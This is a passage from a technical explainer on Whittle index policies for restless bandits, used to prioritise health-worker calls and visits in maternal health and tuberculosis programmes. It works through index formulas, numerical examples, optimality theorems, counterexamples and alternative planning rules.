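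Akbarzadeh and Mahajan prove that an arm is indexable if β is below 0.5, but such a β would suit few health programmes, because a week of engagement a month from now would count for less than a sixteenth as much as one now. They also prove that an arm is indexable if the result of an intervention does not depend on the person's current state, or if an intervention never shifts more than (1 − β) ÷ β of the probability from some next states to others. With β = 0.95, this last limit is about 5 percentage points, so any call with a substantial effect exceeds it.

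### Finding the index by search

If an arm is indexable, a computer can find a state's index by trying different subsidies. Niño-Mora credits this approach to Qian and colleagues, who used it to plan anti-poaching patrols.

1. Choose a range that must contain the index. If calls never do harm, 0 is a safe lower limit for mMitra. A call can add at most one engaged week in every later week, so β ÷ (1 − β) is a safe upper limit, which is 19 when β = 0.95.
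2. Set λ to the midpoint of the range.
3. Solve the one-woman problem by *value iteration*: start with V = 0 in every state, put these values into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation to get new ones, and repeat until they settle.
4. Compare the two options in state s. If leaving her alone is better, the index is below λ, so λ becomes the new upper limit. Otherwise λ becomes the new lower limit.
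5. Go back to step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

Fifteen halvings narrow a subsidy range of 19 to less than 0.001. When β = 0.95, each pass of value iteration removes at least 5 per cent of the remaining error, so about 300 passes are enough for each subsidy. The index of one state therefore takes about 15 × 300 = 4,500 passes. With n states, each pass takes about 2n² multiplications, so a woman with two states needs only about 36,000 multiplications per index. Members of a SAHELI group share the same probabilities, so each index is computed only once for the whole group.

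The search becomes slow when there are many states. Computing all the indices of a 1,000-state arm would take about 9 × 10^12 multiplications, mostly because the computer solves a new dynamic program for every subsidy it tries. Exact methods avoid this by starting with a subsidy so low that the planner intervenes in every state, then calculating the subsidy at which the planner would stop intervening in each one. The lowest of these subsidies is the index of its state. The computer then removes that state and repeats the calculation for those that remain. Only one state changes at each step, so the computer can update its previous solution instead of starting again.

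Akbarzadeh and Mahajan's version works for any indexable arm, in time that grows as n³. Gast and colleagues reduce the main part of the computation to about (2/3)n³ operations, or n³ if the program also checks at each step that no state has returned to the set it left. For 1,000 states, (2/3)n³ is less than a ten-thousandth of the operations the search needs. On a laptop, their program tested and solved an arm with 1,000 states in 0.2 seconds and one with 15,000 states in about eight minutes. They also prove a bound that grows as n^2.5286, but it relies on matrix multiplication methods that are too slow at any practical size.

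### A formula for two states

With two states and R(s) = s, the planner can compute the index with a formula instead of a search. The formula below is derived here from Bellman's equation, not taken from a published source. It assumes a call never lowers a woman's chance of being engaged.

Let Δ_s be her uplift in state s, ρ0 her persistence without calls, and ρ1 her persistence with a call every week. Let D = V(1) − V(0), the advantage of being engaged now over not being engaged. A call in state s raises her chance of being engaged next week by Δ_s, so it is worth βΔ_s × D, and the planner should call her if this is more than λ. But D depends on what the planner does in later weeks, and those decisions depend on λ.

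When the subsidy is high enough, the planner never calls. An engaged woman is then ahead of a disengaged one by 1 this week, and a share ρ0 of her lead carries over from each week to the next. Her total discounted lead D therefore satisfies D = 1 + βρ0 × D, which gives D = 1 ÷ (1 − βρ0). As the subsidy falls, a call first becomes worthwhile in the state with the larger uplift Δ_s, at λ = βΔ_s ÷ (1 − βρ0).

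Then begin again with a subsidy so low that the planner calls every week, which makes D = 1 ÷ (1 − βρ1). As the subsidy rises, the state with the smaller uplift is the first in which a call stops being worthwhile, at λ = βΔ_s ÷ (1 − βρ1). The two indices are therefore

W(state with the larger uplift) = βΔ_s ÷ (1 − βρ0)

W(state with the smaller uplift) = βΔ_s ÷ (1 − βρ1).

We still need to check that neither state switches back between the two indices. The uplifts differ by as much as the persistences (Δ_1 − Δ_0 = ρ1 − ρ0), and a few lines of algebra then show that the second index is never higher than the first. Between the two indices, the planner calls only in the state with the larger uplift. Each state therefore switches once, so every arm of this kind is indexable. If the uplifts are equal, so are the persistences, and the two formulas give the same value.

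For Meena, the invented mother whose listening we simulated earlier, the first formula without discounting gives an index of 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 when she is not engaged. This equals the number of engaged weeks that a single call added in that state. When she is engaged, the second formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, which is less than the 0.25 weeks that a single call added. The 0.25 figure assumed that she would get no more calls, but at a subsidy as low as 0.17 the planner would call her whenever she stopped listening, so preventing a lapse gains less.

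### Two mothers compared

Two more invented mothers, A and B, show how the index can disagree with immediate uplift. The discount factor is 0.95.

| | Chance of engagement next week, no call | Chance with a call | Uplift | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, not engaged | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| A, engaged | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| B, not engaged | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| B, engaged | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

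A's persistence is 0.70 without calls and 0.45 with them. When she is not engaged, her index is 0.95 × 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.285 ÷ 0.335, or 0.85. B's persistence is 0.20 without calls and 0.05 with them, and her index when not engaged is 0.4275 ÷ 0.81, or 0.53.

Value iteration gives the same answer. The next table shows A's problem at two subsidies, one just below her index and one just above it. After each pass, the value of a call when she is not engaged is 0.95 × 0.30 × D.

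| Passes | D, subsidy 0.80 | Value of a call | D, subsidy 0.90 | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.74 | 2.60 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 0.83 | 2.93 | 0.84 |
| Limit | 2.90 | 0.83 | 2.99 | 0.85 |

At a subsidy of 0.80, the call is worth 0.83, so the planner should make it. At 0.90, the call is worth only 0.85, so the planner should leave her alone. The best action therefore switches between these two subsidies, as the formula predicts. For each of the four indices, the best action also changes from calling to not calling between a subsidy 0.01 below the index and one 0.01 above it.

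If neither mother is engaged, a rule based only on next week's engagement would select B, because a call raises her chance of being engaged that week by 0.45, compared with 0.30 for A. But B soon stops listening whether or not she had a call, so her gain falls to 0.09 in the second week and 0.02 in the third. Without discounting, her gains total 0.56 engaged weeks. A is hard to bring back but tends to stay once she returns, so her gains of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and so on add up to a full week.

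If both are engaged, B has priority because B's index is 0.30 and A's is 0.08. A will probably keep listening anyway, and a call raises her chance only from 0.90 to 0.95. We can also compute A's index using marginal work. Suppose the planner calls A whenever she is not engaged and is considering one extra call while she is engaged. The extra call adds 0.077 discounted engaged weeks and avoids 0.077 discounted later calls, because she is less likely to lapse. The marginal work is therefore 1 − 0.077 = 0.923 calls, and the index is 0.077 ÷ 0.923 = 0.083.

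The same indices show how a price can replace a budget. Suppose a programme has 500 women like A and 500 like B.

| Passive subsidy | Whom the planner calls | Average calls per week in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.53 to 0.85 | A when not engaged | 83 |
| 0.30 to 0.53 | A and B when not engaged | 283 |
| 0.08 to 0.30 | A when not engaged, B always | 583 |
| Below 0.08 | Everyone | 1,000 |

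If the programme can make 83 calls a week on average, any subsidy between 0.53 and 0.85 leads to that number of calls, all of them to disengaged women like A. In an average week, about 83 more women are engaged than if nobody received a call. If the calls went to disengaged women like B instead, the gain would be only 47.

The two rules disagree because the women differ. If all 1,000 were like A, both the index and the immediate uplift would give priority to those who were not engaged. Liu and Zhao (2008) prove a similar result in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* for radio channels that switch between good and bad. When all the channels have the same switching probabilities, the Whittle rule makes the same choices as the *myopic* rule, which considers only the next reward.

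The index also depends on how long the women will stay in the programme. The formula assumes an unlimited future, but mMitra ends when the child outgrows it. With four weeks left, counting the current one, A's index when not engaged is 0.60 and B's is 0.52. With three weeks left they are 0.47 and 0.51. B moves ahead because A has too little time to benefit from her persistence. In the final week both are zero, since a call has no effect until the following week. *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Mate, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) proves that the index is low when little time remains, and calls this *index decay*. The paper studies programmes that people join and leave at different times. In these programmes, using an index that doesn't account for the leaving date can result in calls to people who are about to leave. The paper's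 method takes the date into account and runs about a hundred times faster than earlier methods of similar accuracy.

### When the planner sees a state only on contact

A health worker supporting tuberculosis patients may have to visit or phone a patient to learn whether they are taking their medicine. Between contacts, the arm's state is a *belief*, the probability that the patient is in the good state.

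Suppose ARMMAN could learn whether Meena was listening only by calling her. If the worker found her not engaged, the planner's belief that she was engaged would fall from 0.40 to 0.28 over the next four weeks, as in the earlier example of a single call. If the worker found her engaged, the belief would be 0.80, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.37 over the same weeks. Both sequences drift towards her long-run average of 0.25. The planner therefore needs to know only what the worker found at the last call and how long ago it was.

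Mate, Killian and colleagues named this model in *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (2020) after the way a contact "collapses" the uncertainty. It builds on Liu and Zhao's radio model, where a device learns a channel's state only by using it. Liu and Zhao proved that their model is indexable and found a formula for its index, but in their model, using a channel does not change how it behaves later. A visit is meant to affect a patient's later state, so the collapsing bandit gives each action its own transition probabilities.

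The 2020 paper proves that a collapsing bandit is indexable if a threshold policy is optimal at every subsidy, and gives conditions on the transition probabilities that guarantee this. For instance, acting when the belief is low is optimal if an intervention helps people in the bad state so much that their earlier state hardly matters afterwards. The only other possible form of policy acts when the belief is between two cut-offs. Mate and colleagues never found a case where such a policy was optimal and conjectured that there is none. If they are right, every collapsing bandit is indexable.

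Thresholds also make the index quick to compute. A policy that acts when the belief is low is defined by two waiting times, one after finding a patient in the bad state and one after finding them in the good state. Plotted against the subsidy, the average reward of each such policy is a straight line. The index of a belief is the subsidy at which acting now and waiting one more day have equal value, which is where two of these lines cross.

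Mate and colleagues tested this method, Threshold Whittle, in simulations based on the daily records of real tuberculosis patients. With 200 patients over 180 days, one run took 3 seconds, while Qian and colleagues' binary search took 3,708 seconds. Patients did almost equally well under both methods. Threshold Whittle was still accurate when only 20 per cent of the simulated patients met the threshold condition. The speed-up is convincing, but the size of the benefit to patients is less certain, because the records did not show which patients had received an intervention and the researchers had to assume how much one would help.

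### A closed-form index for treatment adherence

Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, obtain a complete formula for the index by making a stronger assumption about contact. In their model, an adherent patient lapses with probability p, and a lapsed patient recovers without help with probability q. A contact immediately restores adherence, after which the patient lapses with probability p as usual, so later adherence does not depend on what the worker finds. If x is the probability that the patient is not adherent, it becomes p after a contact and p + ρx after a period without one, where ρ = 1 − p − q is the patient's persistence.

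They used partial conservation laws to prove that the model is indexable. If r is the value of one adherent period, the immediate gain from a contact is rx. The index equals rx when x is at most p. When x is at least p ÷ (p + q), the level it approaches if nobody contacts the patient, the index is

W(x) = rx ÷ (1 − βρ).

Like the formula for two fully visible states, this is an immediate gain divided by one minus the discounted persistence. The earlier formula has an extra β because a call to a mother takes effect only in the following week. Between the two levels, the index rises in straight segments.

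With p = 0.3, q = 0.2, r = 1 and β = 0.95, a patient has x = 0.30 in the period after a contact, and the index is also 0.30. One period later, x is 0.45 and the index is 0.59. After a long time without contact, x approaches 0.60 and the index approaches 1.14, almost twice the immediate gain.

For a given x, a higher chance of lapsing never raises the index and usually lowers it. A higher chance of spontaneous recovery, q, lowers the index when x is high, because the patient may well recover without help, but raises it at some intermediate values of x.

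The myopic rule ranks patients by rx alone, so it ignores how long the benefit of a contact will last. Consider two patients who have certainly lapsed, both with q = 0.01 and r = 1. One lapses with probability 0.05 per period and the other with probability 0.35. With β = 0.99, the formula gives them indices of 14.4 and 2.7, but the myopic rule treats them as equal. It also tends to return to the second patient sooner after each contact, because that patient's x rises faster.

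Niño-Mora and Pellitero García compared the rules in 1,560 simulated programmes with 100 to 1,000 patients. They measured each rule against the upper limit from the relaxed budget. Some programmes had two types of patient, some had three, and some had three types with individual variation.

| Rule | Average shortfall from the upper limit, by group of programmes |
|---|---|
| Whittle | 0.4% in all three |
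| Lagrangian, using the full budget | 0.4% in all three |
| Contacting patients in rotation | 3.6%, 5.2%, 4.9% |
| Myopic | 10.1%, 12.2%, 9.1% |
| No contact | 61.6%, 63.8%, 58.5% |

The myopic rule did worse than contacting patients in rotation, which at least reaches the patients who would stay adherent for a long time. The Lagrangian rule did as well as Whittle's. It first finds the Lagrange multiplier that balances the relaxed budget for the whole population, then uses that multiplier to rank patients by how much a contact would gain. It does not require indexability, but the multiplier depends on who is in the programme, whereas a patient's Whittle index does not.

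The Whittle rule's advantage over the myopic rule was greatest when capacity was tight. When a programme could contact 5 per cent of its patients in each period, the Whittle rule's average reward was 13 to 21 per cent higher, depending on the group. At 20 per cent capacity, it was 5 to 6 per cent higher. These simulations favoured planning ahead, because the researchers deliberately chose patients who rarely recover without help and gave every rule the correct probabilities. The average advantage also fell to 2 per cent in the two-type programmes where an adherent period was worth twice as much for the more persistent type.

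## How far the Whittle rule can be trusted

Under a strict weekly budget, the Whittle rule can be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on how people behave and how long the programme lasts.

### Why planners adopted it

The Whittle rule takes little computation. SAHELI's 20 groups with two states each need only 40 indices, leaving aside the sleeping states. Doubling the number of women roughly doubles the computation each week, whereas the computation needed to solve the problem exactly grows exponentially.

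The Whittle rule produces a ranked list, which staff can use without understanding the calculation behind it. A woman's index does not depend on K or on who else is enrolled, so if a health worker is ill and the team can make 150 calls instead of 225, they stop at the 150th name.

If people change state only when the planner intervenes, every arm is indexable and the Whittle index equals the Gittins index from older bandit theory. The Whittle rule is therefore optimal in this case when the planner can reach only one person per period.

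The Whittle rule has also performed well in simulations. In the treatment-adherence simulations described earlier, it came within 0.4 per cent of the upper limit on average. *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic Optimality of Whittle Index Policy* (Gast, Gaujal and Yan, 2020) compared it with the true optimum in populations of 10 to 50 arms. The loss could be below 0.1 per cent in ordinary cases and was around 4 per cent in an unfavourable special case.

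### What Weber and Weiss proved

Whittle conjectured in 1988 that the rule's loss per person would vanish as N and K grew in fixed proportion. Weber and Weiss proved this under certain conditions in *On an index policy for restless bandits* (1990).

- All arms are identical, with the same finite set of states, transition probabilities and rewards.
- Each arm is *unichain*, meaning that under any policy its long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state.
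- The arms are indexable.
- The planner maximises the average reward per period over an unlimited future, without discounting.
- N and K grow towards infinity with K/N fixed.
- The population has the global attractor property under the Whittle rule.

In their model, arms change state one at a time in continuous time. In a weekly model, all arms change state at once, and they must also be *aperiodic*, which rules out arms that cycle through their states in a fixed rhythm. Under these conditions, the rule's reward per arm approaches the upper limit set by the relaxed budget as the number of arms grows. No policy can exceed that limit, so the rule is asymptotically optimal.

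Weber and Weiss showed that even without the last condition, the reward per arm of the best policy always approaches the upper limit. Suppose 10,000 women all have the probabilities of Meena, the invented mother from earlier, and the budget averages 2,000 calls a week. The best relaxed policy calls each disengaged woman with probability one third. The number of calls then varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 40, or 2 per cent of the budget, so a strict limit of 2,000 requires only small changes to that policy. The changes are proportionally smaller in a larger population.

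This argument assumes that the population already has the right mix of states. The global attractor property is the condition that the Whittle rule brings it there from any starting mix. To check it, we replace the random numbers of women in each state with their expected values. Let x be the share of women who are engaged. The rule calls disengaged women first, so as long as at least 20 per cent are disengaged, the share next week is

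0.10 + 0.60x + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.16 + 0.60x.

If fewer than 20 per cent are disengaged, the spare calls go to engaged women, and the share is 0.32 + 0.40x.

| Week | Share engaged, starting with nobody engaged | Starting with everybody engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 72% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 4 | 35% | 47% |
| 8 | 39% | 41% |
| Limit | 40% | 40% |

The two populations converge because the multipliers of x, 0.60 and 0.40, lie strictly between −1 and 1. These multipliers are Meena's persistence without calls and with them. With two states, the multipliers are always persistences, and they stay in that range under the unichain and aperiodic conditions. The gap between any two starting mixes therefore shrinks every week, so identical two-state arms that meet these conditions always have the global attractor property.

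Weber and Weiss (1991), in *Addendum to 'On an Index Policy for Restless Bandits'*, proved that the property holds for every indexable three-state arm in continuous time. Their proof rules out cycles with a classical test for differential equations in two variables. In a weekly model, however, the property can fail even with three states.

SAHELI does not meet the first condition because its groups have different transition probabilities. According to *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025), the result also holds for a related class of priority rules with several types of arm, but it still depends on the global attractor property. This property remains hard to prove. *Lag* (2026), which studies how to assign reusable resources to incoming requests, assumes it and notes that researchers usually support it with numerical evidence.

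### Populations that never settle

Weber and Weiss also found an indexable arm for which the rule is not asymptotically optimal. The arm has four states, and the planner must keep 83.5 per cent of the arms active at all times (Weber 2013, *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*).

| State | Moves (rate per unit of time) | Reward if active | Reward if passive | Share of arms at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
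| 1 | To 2 (1), to 4 (1) | 10 | 0 | 40.9% |
| 2 | To 1 (2) | 10 | 1 | 32.7% |
| 3, active | To 2 (0.28), to 4 (0.0025) | 10 | – | 10.0%, with passive |
| 3, passive | To 2 (56), to 4 (0.5) | – | 10 | 10.0%, with active |
| 4 | To 1 (1), to 2 (1), to 3 (0.5) | 0 | 10 | 16.4% |

Every arm can earn 10 if the planner activates all arms in states 1 and 2, none in state 4, and most of those in state 3. At equilibrium, only about 0.1 per cent of all arms are passive in state 3, but they account for about two thirds of departures from it because a passive arm leaves 200 times as fast as an active one. If states 1 and 2 hold slightly more arms than usual, the planner has to leave more arms passive in state 3. Those arms quickly move to state 2, which then takes up even more of the budget. As a result, the mix of states keeps cycling and never reaches equilibrium.

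The Whittle rule loses very little here, earning 9.9993 per arm instead of 10. Weber and Weiss concluded from numerical work that such counterexamples are extremely rare and the losses very small. Their conclusion became a common argument for using the rule without checking the conditions.

Gast and colleagues tested how rare the failures are in discrete time. For each number of states, they generated ten million random arms. They counted an arm as unstable if, for at least one budget size, a small disturbance to the equilibrium mix would grow.

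| Number of states | Not indexable | Indexable but unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 653 | 9,878 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 5 | 82 |
| 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the unstable cases examined, too many arms were in a high-priority state one period and too few the next, and these swings grew until they settled into a two-period cycle. The Whittle rule then earns the average reward over the cycle, which is generally below the upper limit, and adding more arms does not close the gap.

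These numbers are reassuring only for arms like those tested, where any state can lead to any other. Indexability failed far more often in arms where some moves between states are impossible, such as those that record a woman's history, and stability could also fail more often there.

### How quickly the loss shrinks

The practical value of the infinite-population theorem depends on how quickly the rule's loss shrinks as the population N grows. Gast and colleagues proved that the total loss is at most b × e^(−cN), where b and c are positive numbers that do not depend on N. This bound requires a slightly stronger version of the attractor property, the *uniform global attractor property*, in which the population approaches equilibrium within a time limit that is the same for every starting mix. The equilibrium must also be *non-singular*, meaning that the budget runs out partway through the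 people in some state rather than exactly at the boundary between two states.

One of their examples shows why the boundary matters. Suppose a fair coin decides each person's state every week, whether or not anyone calls, and a call earns 1 if the person has heads and 0 otherwise. With 100 people and 50 calls, the planner would earn 50 a week if exactly half had heads every week. The average is only 48, because some weeks have fewer heads than calls and others have more. With 60 calls, heads rarely outnumber calls, and the average is 49.96, against a maximum possible average of 50.

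With 10,000 people and 5,000 calls, the loss is about 20, or 0.4 per cent. The proportional loss shrinks as 1/√N, so the population must be four times as large to halve it. With 6,000 calls, the loss is practically zero. Gast and colleagues simulated a three-state example in which the loss per arm halved with roughly every 20 to 30 extra arms when the budget covered 30 or 50 per cent of all arms. At 40 per cent, where the equilibrium was singular, the loss per arm shrank only as 1/√N.

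For programmes with thousands of people, even the slower rate would usually be good enough. The more serious problems arise when a programme does not meet the theorem's other conditions.

### Greedy and reliable patients

In *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle*, Ghosh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2023) constructed a health care example in which the rule does very badly. It has two types of patient, each in one of three states: start, engaged or dropout. A *greedy* patient responds to a first call but drops out after one engaged period, whatever the health worker does. A *reliable* patient stays engaged as long as the calls continue.

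| Patient and state | After a call | Without a call | Reward in this state | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, start | Engaged | Dropout | 0 | β |
| Greedy, engaged | Dropout | Dropout | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable, start | Engaged | Dropout | 0 | β(1 − ε) |
| Reliable, engaged | Engaged | Dropout | 1 − ε | β(1 − ε) |
| Either, dropout | Dropout | Dropout | 0 | 0 |

Every transition is certain, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. To find the indices, let λ be the passive subsidy. Leaving a patient alone forever is worth λ ÷ (1 − β). Calling a greedy patient once and then stopping is worth β + βλ ÷ (1 − β), which equals the value of leaving the patient alone when λ = β. Calling a reliable patient in every period is worth β(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − β), which equals the value of leaving the patient alone when λ = β(1 − ε).

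Suppose there are 100 patients of each type, all in the start state, and the health workers can make 100 calls per period. Let ε = 0.1 and β = 0.95. The greedy patients have an index of 0.95 and the reliable ones 0.855, so the Whittle rule gives all 100 calls to greedy patients. They are engaged for one period, for a total discounted reward of 95. Meanwhile, the reliable patients drop out for good, and later calls achieve nothing.

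If the health workers call the reliable patients in every period instead, the total is 100 × 0.855 ÷ 0.05 = 1,710, or 18 times as much. In general, the optimal reward is at least (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − β) times the reward from the Whittle rule. This ratio grows without limit as β approaches 1 and does not depend on the number of patients.

Both types of patient are indexable, but this guarantees only that every state has a well-defined Whittle index. Indexability concerns each patient alone, but the failure comes from how patients compete for calls.

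The index treats calls as equally scarce in every period, but in this example they are scarce only in the first, when 200 patients could benefit and only 100 calls are available. After that, at most 100 patients can benefit in any period, so calling one never means passing over another who could benefit. If later calls don't have to be rationed, a first call to a reliable patient is worth 17.1 and one to a greedy patient is worth 0.95. The index instead compares the return per call, which is slightly higher for a single call to a greedy patient than for each of the repeated calls to a reliable one.

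The example is extreme because anyone who misses one call is lost forever. A constant price should also be a better approximation in a programme like mMitra, where new women keep enrolling and calls are always scarce. The danger is greater when a whole group starts together and many could drop out early.

### A long-run guarantee and a short programme

The example does not contradict Weber and Weiss, because it breaks several of their conditions, including by having two types of arm. Ghosh and colleagues combined the types into one arm with five states: greedy-start, greedy-engaged, reliable-start, reliable-engaged and dropout. All the arms are then identical, half of them start in each start state, and the result is exactly the same.

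The five-state arm is still not unichain, because dropouts never return and reliable patients can stay engaged forever. A third version fixes this by giving dropouts a 20 per cent chance of returning in each period, with either start state equally likely. A patient in a start state also has a 5 per cent chance of becoming engaged without a call, and an engaged reliable patient has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out even when called. Ghosh and colleagues did not prove that this version has the global attractor property, but the population settled to the same mix in all their simulations. With ε = 0.01, they estimated the following rewards.

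| Setting | Whittle rule | Optimal policy, at least | Loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.95 | 7.33 | 8.65 | 15% |
| β = 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.86 | 37% |
| 20 periods, no discounting | 7.41 | 9.11 | 19% |
| β = 0.95, rarer random moves | 3.04 | 9.32 | 67% |

This version appears to meet every condition on the arms, so the rule should be asymptotically optimal for the long-run average. The losses arise because a programme that has an end date or discounts the future never reaches the long run. The relevant quantity is the *mixing time*, roughly how long a population's starting mix continues to affect its later mix.

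In the last row, a dropout has a 2 per cent chance of returning in each period, so the average wait is 50 periods. With β = 0.95, most of the total reward comes from the first few dozen periods. The Whittle rule lets reliable patients drop out at the beginning, and they usually return too late to add much to the total. Ghosh and colleagues found that the rule's reward moved towards the optimum when they lengthened the programme or made returns more frequent.

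For two-state arms, persistence can be used to judge whether a guarantee about the long-run average is useful for a short programme. With Meena's persistence of 0.60, less than 1 per cent of any initial difference remains after 12 weeks. If her persistence were 0.95, more than half would remain, and the guarantee would be little help in predicting the results of a 12-week programme, even though the arm satisfied every condition of the theorem.

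### Planning with expected numbers

Ghosh and colleagues propose *mean-field planning*, which works with the number of people in each state and replaces random outcomes with their averages. If five people each have a 30 per cent chance of staying in one state and a 70 per cent chance of moving to another, the plan assumes that 1.5 people will be in the first state and 3.5 in the second.

1. Count how many people in each group are in each state now.
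2. Solve a linear program for the rest of the programme. It chooses how many people in each group and state to call in each week, with a separate budget for every week.
3. Make this week's calls, rounding fractions down. Next week, count again and solve a new program.

With a separate budget for each week, the value of a call can vary from week to week, so the plan favours the reliable patients in the example above. The method works without indexability, a global attractor or identical arms, but it requires groups that are large compared with the number of states, and it involves solving a linear program each week.

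The proof guarantees a loss per person that shrinks as 1/√N, and Ghosh and colleagues give an example where the loss is that large. The guarantee is weak for long programmes because the total loss it allows grows with the square of the number of weeks. For 96,158 women in 40 groups over ten weeks, their formula allows a shortfall of about 89,000 engaged weeks, but a programme making 1,000 calls a week would make only 10,000 calls in that time. The guarantee is therefore almost no use for a programme like mMitra, and the evidence has to come from simulations.

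Ghosh and colleagues ran one with these numbers of women, groups and weekly calls, using transition probabilities estimated from ARMMAN's records and β = 0.95. They compared mean-field planning with the usual Whittle rule and with a version that took the end date into account. Mean-field planning did better than both, with an average reward about 200 higher than the Whittle rule's. They describe this as about 20 per cent more engagement per call, but the figure may mean 0.2 more engaged women per call (200 women over 1,000 calls), which is not necessarily a 20 per cent improvement on the Whittle rule. The extra 200 women are about 0.2 per cent of those enrolled.

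The advantage remained with 40 to 100 groups, but it depends on the estimated effects of calls, and most of the women in the records had never received one. The simulation also used the same probabilities for planning and for generating the women's behaviour, so it shows what each method could achieve if the estimates were correct.

In a simulation of tuberculosis care with visits as well as calls, mean-field planning did about as well as a version of the Whittle rule extended to handle several actions. In a third simulation, with greedy patients, reliable patients and others who stayed engaged without help, it did much better than the Whittle rule. The size of its advantage depends heavily on whether the programme includes people who need sustained attention from the start.

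### Other rules for large populations

Most of the alternatives begin with a smaller linear program that describes one person in the long run. Its unknowns are the shares of time the person spends in each state under each action. The shares must add up to 1, the total share of time with a call must equal K/N, and the flow into each state must equal the flow out. In the solution for women like Meena with a 20 per cent budget, each woman spends 40 per cent of the time engaged, 20 per cent disengaged and called, and 40 per cent disengaged and not called.

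*LP-priority* rules turn this solution into a ranking. The planner first calls people in states where the solution assigns everyone a call, then those in the state where it assigns calls to only some people, and then anyone else. These rules do not need indexability, but they still need a global attractor, because a fixed ranking can make the population cycle, as the Whittle rule can.

In *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2023), Hong and colleagues removed this condition with a method called *Follow-the-Virtual-Advice*. Each woman has a simulated double, and the doubles start in the ideal mix of states. Every week the computer uses the linear program to choose which doubles to call. In Meena's case, each disengaged double has a one-third chance of being chosen. With 10,000 women, about 2,000 doubles are chosen. The health workers then call the corresponding real women, adding or leaving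 out a few to meet the budget.

If a woman and her double are in the same state and receive the same action, the computer copies her next state to the double, so they stay together. Otherwise the double moves independently until they reach the same state. The doubles always keep the ideal mix, and they gradually bring the real women to it. The loss per person shrinks as 1/√N. A weekly model needs a *synchronisation* condition, which ensures that women and their doubles reach the same state, while a continuous-time model needs only the unichain condition.

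A health worker might find the resulting list strange, because it can include an engaged woman whose double is disengaged. In a lecture, Gast (2024) judged that the method is asymptotically optimal in theory but not in practice, whereas the Whittle rule works extremely well in practice.

Hong, Xie and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption*. Their *two-set policy* selects a large group of arms whose mix of states is already close to ideal and applies an LP-priority rule to it. A second group follows the proportions in the linear program, which moves its mix towards the ideal, and its arms gradually join the first group. The remaining arms use up the rest of the budget. In simulations, the policy beat earlier ones on some problems and was competitive overall.

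The two-set policy has an exponentially small loss if the equilibrium is *locally stable*, meaning that small disturbances die out, and if the linear program calls some but not all people in exactly one state. Hong and colleagues also proved that for a large class of problems without local stability, every policy falls short of the upper limit by at least an amount of order 1/√N.

| Rule | Main conditions | Loss per person |
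|---|---|---|
| Whittle | Indexable, unichain and aperiodic, uniform global attractor, non-singular | Exponentially small |
| LP-priority | Unichain and aperiodic, uniform global attractor, one partly called state | Exponentially small |
| Mean-field planning | End date or discounting, large groups | Order 1/√N |
| Follow-the-Virtual-Advice | Unichain, synchronisation in weekly models | Order 1/√N |
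| Set-expansion (an earlier relative of the two-set policy) | Unichain and aperiodic under the best one-person policy | Order 1/√N |
| Two-set | As for set-expansion, plus local stability and one partly called state | Exponentially small |

Except for the one for mean-field planning, these guarantees concern the long-run average, so, like the Whittle rule's, they may not apply to a short programme. Most also assume identical arms, although Hong and colleagues extended Follow-the-Virtual-Advice to arms that differ.

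Gast prefers *model predictive control*, in which the planner looks ahead a limited number of periods, carries out only the first step of the plan and then plans again. Mean-field planning also works this way. Gast calls model predictive control the best of both worlds because it performs well in practice and has a guarantee. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) extends the approach to arms that differ from one another, the case that matters for health programmes.

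*Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) notes that policies based on expected numbers take more computation than Whittle indices but have more general proofs of asymptotic optimality. These policies also require solving the problem again whenever the budget or the people enrolled change. This extra work is small for a weekly list of calls, so the case for the Whittle rule depends mainly on its simplicity and on how little performance it loses in the programme at hand.

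### Checks before relying on the index

A planner can measure that loss before using the rule, with the same transition probabilities that produced the indices.

1. **Test each type of person for indexability.** The fast programs described earlier do this while computing the indices. Two-state arms with harmless calls always pass, but a model with added history may not.

2. **Compare the rule with the upper limit.** Simulate the programme with its real population, budget, starting mix and length. Then solve the linear program for the same number of weeks, which gives a limit that no policy can beat. If the Whittle rule comes within 1 per cent of it, no other rule can gain more than that. The comparison should also look at the extra engagement that calls produce, because most listening happens without them and can hide a large difference between rules. If there is a sizeable gap, simulating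 mean-field planning will show how much of it is achievable.

3. **Check that the population settles.** Replace random outcomes with their averages, as in the example with 10,000 women, and run the rule from many starting mixes. Gast and colleagues used 100,000 random ones. They also checked the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes small changes near equilibrium. These show whether a disturbance shrinks or grows each week. Apart from one eigenvalue that is always 1, because the shares must add up to 1, all should be smaller than 1 in size.

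If the earlier programme, with 500 women like A and 500 like B, can make 150 calls a week, then at equilibrium the rule calls all 83 or so disengaged A women and gives the other 67 calls to disengaged B women. The relevant eigenvalues are 0.40 and 0.20, so disturbances die out quickly. A short calculation shows that any mixture of two-state groups is stable near equilibrium, provided that nobody's transitions are certain. The result does not cover sleeping states, so a model that includes them needs its own check.

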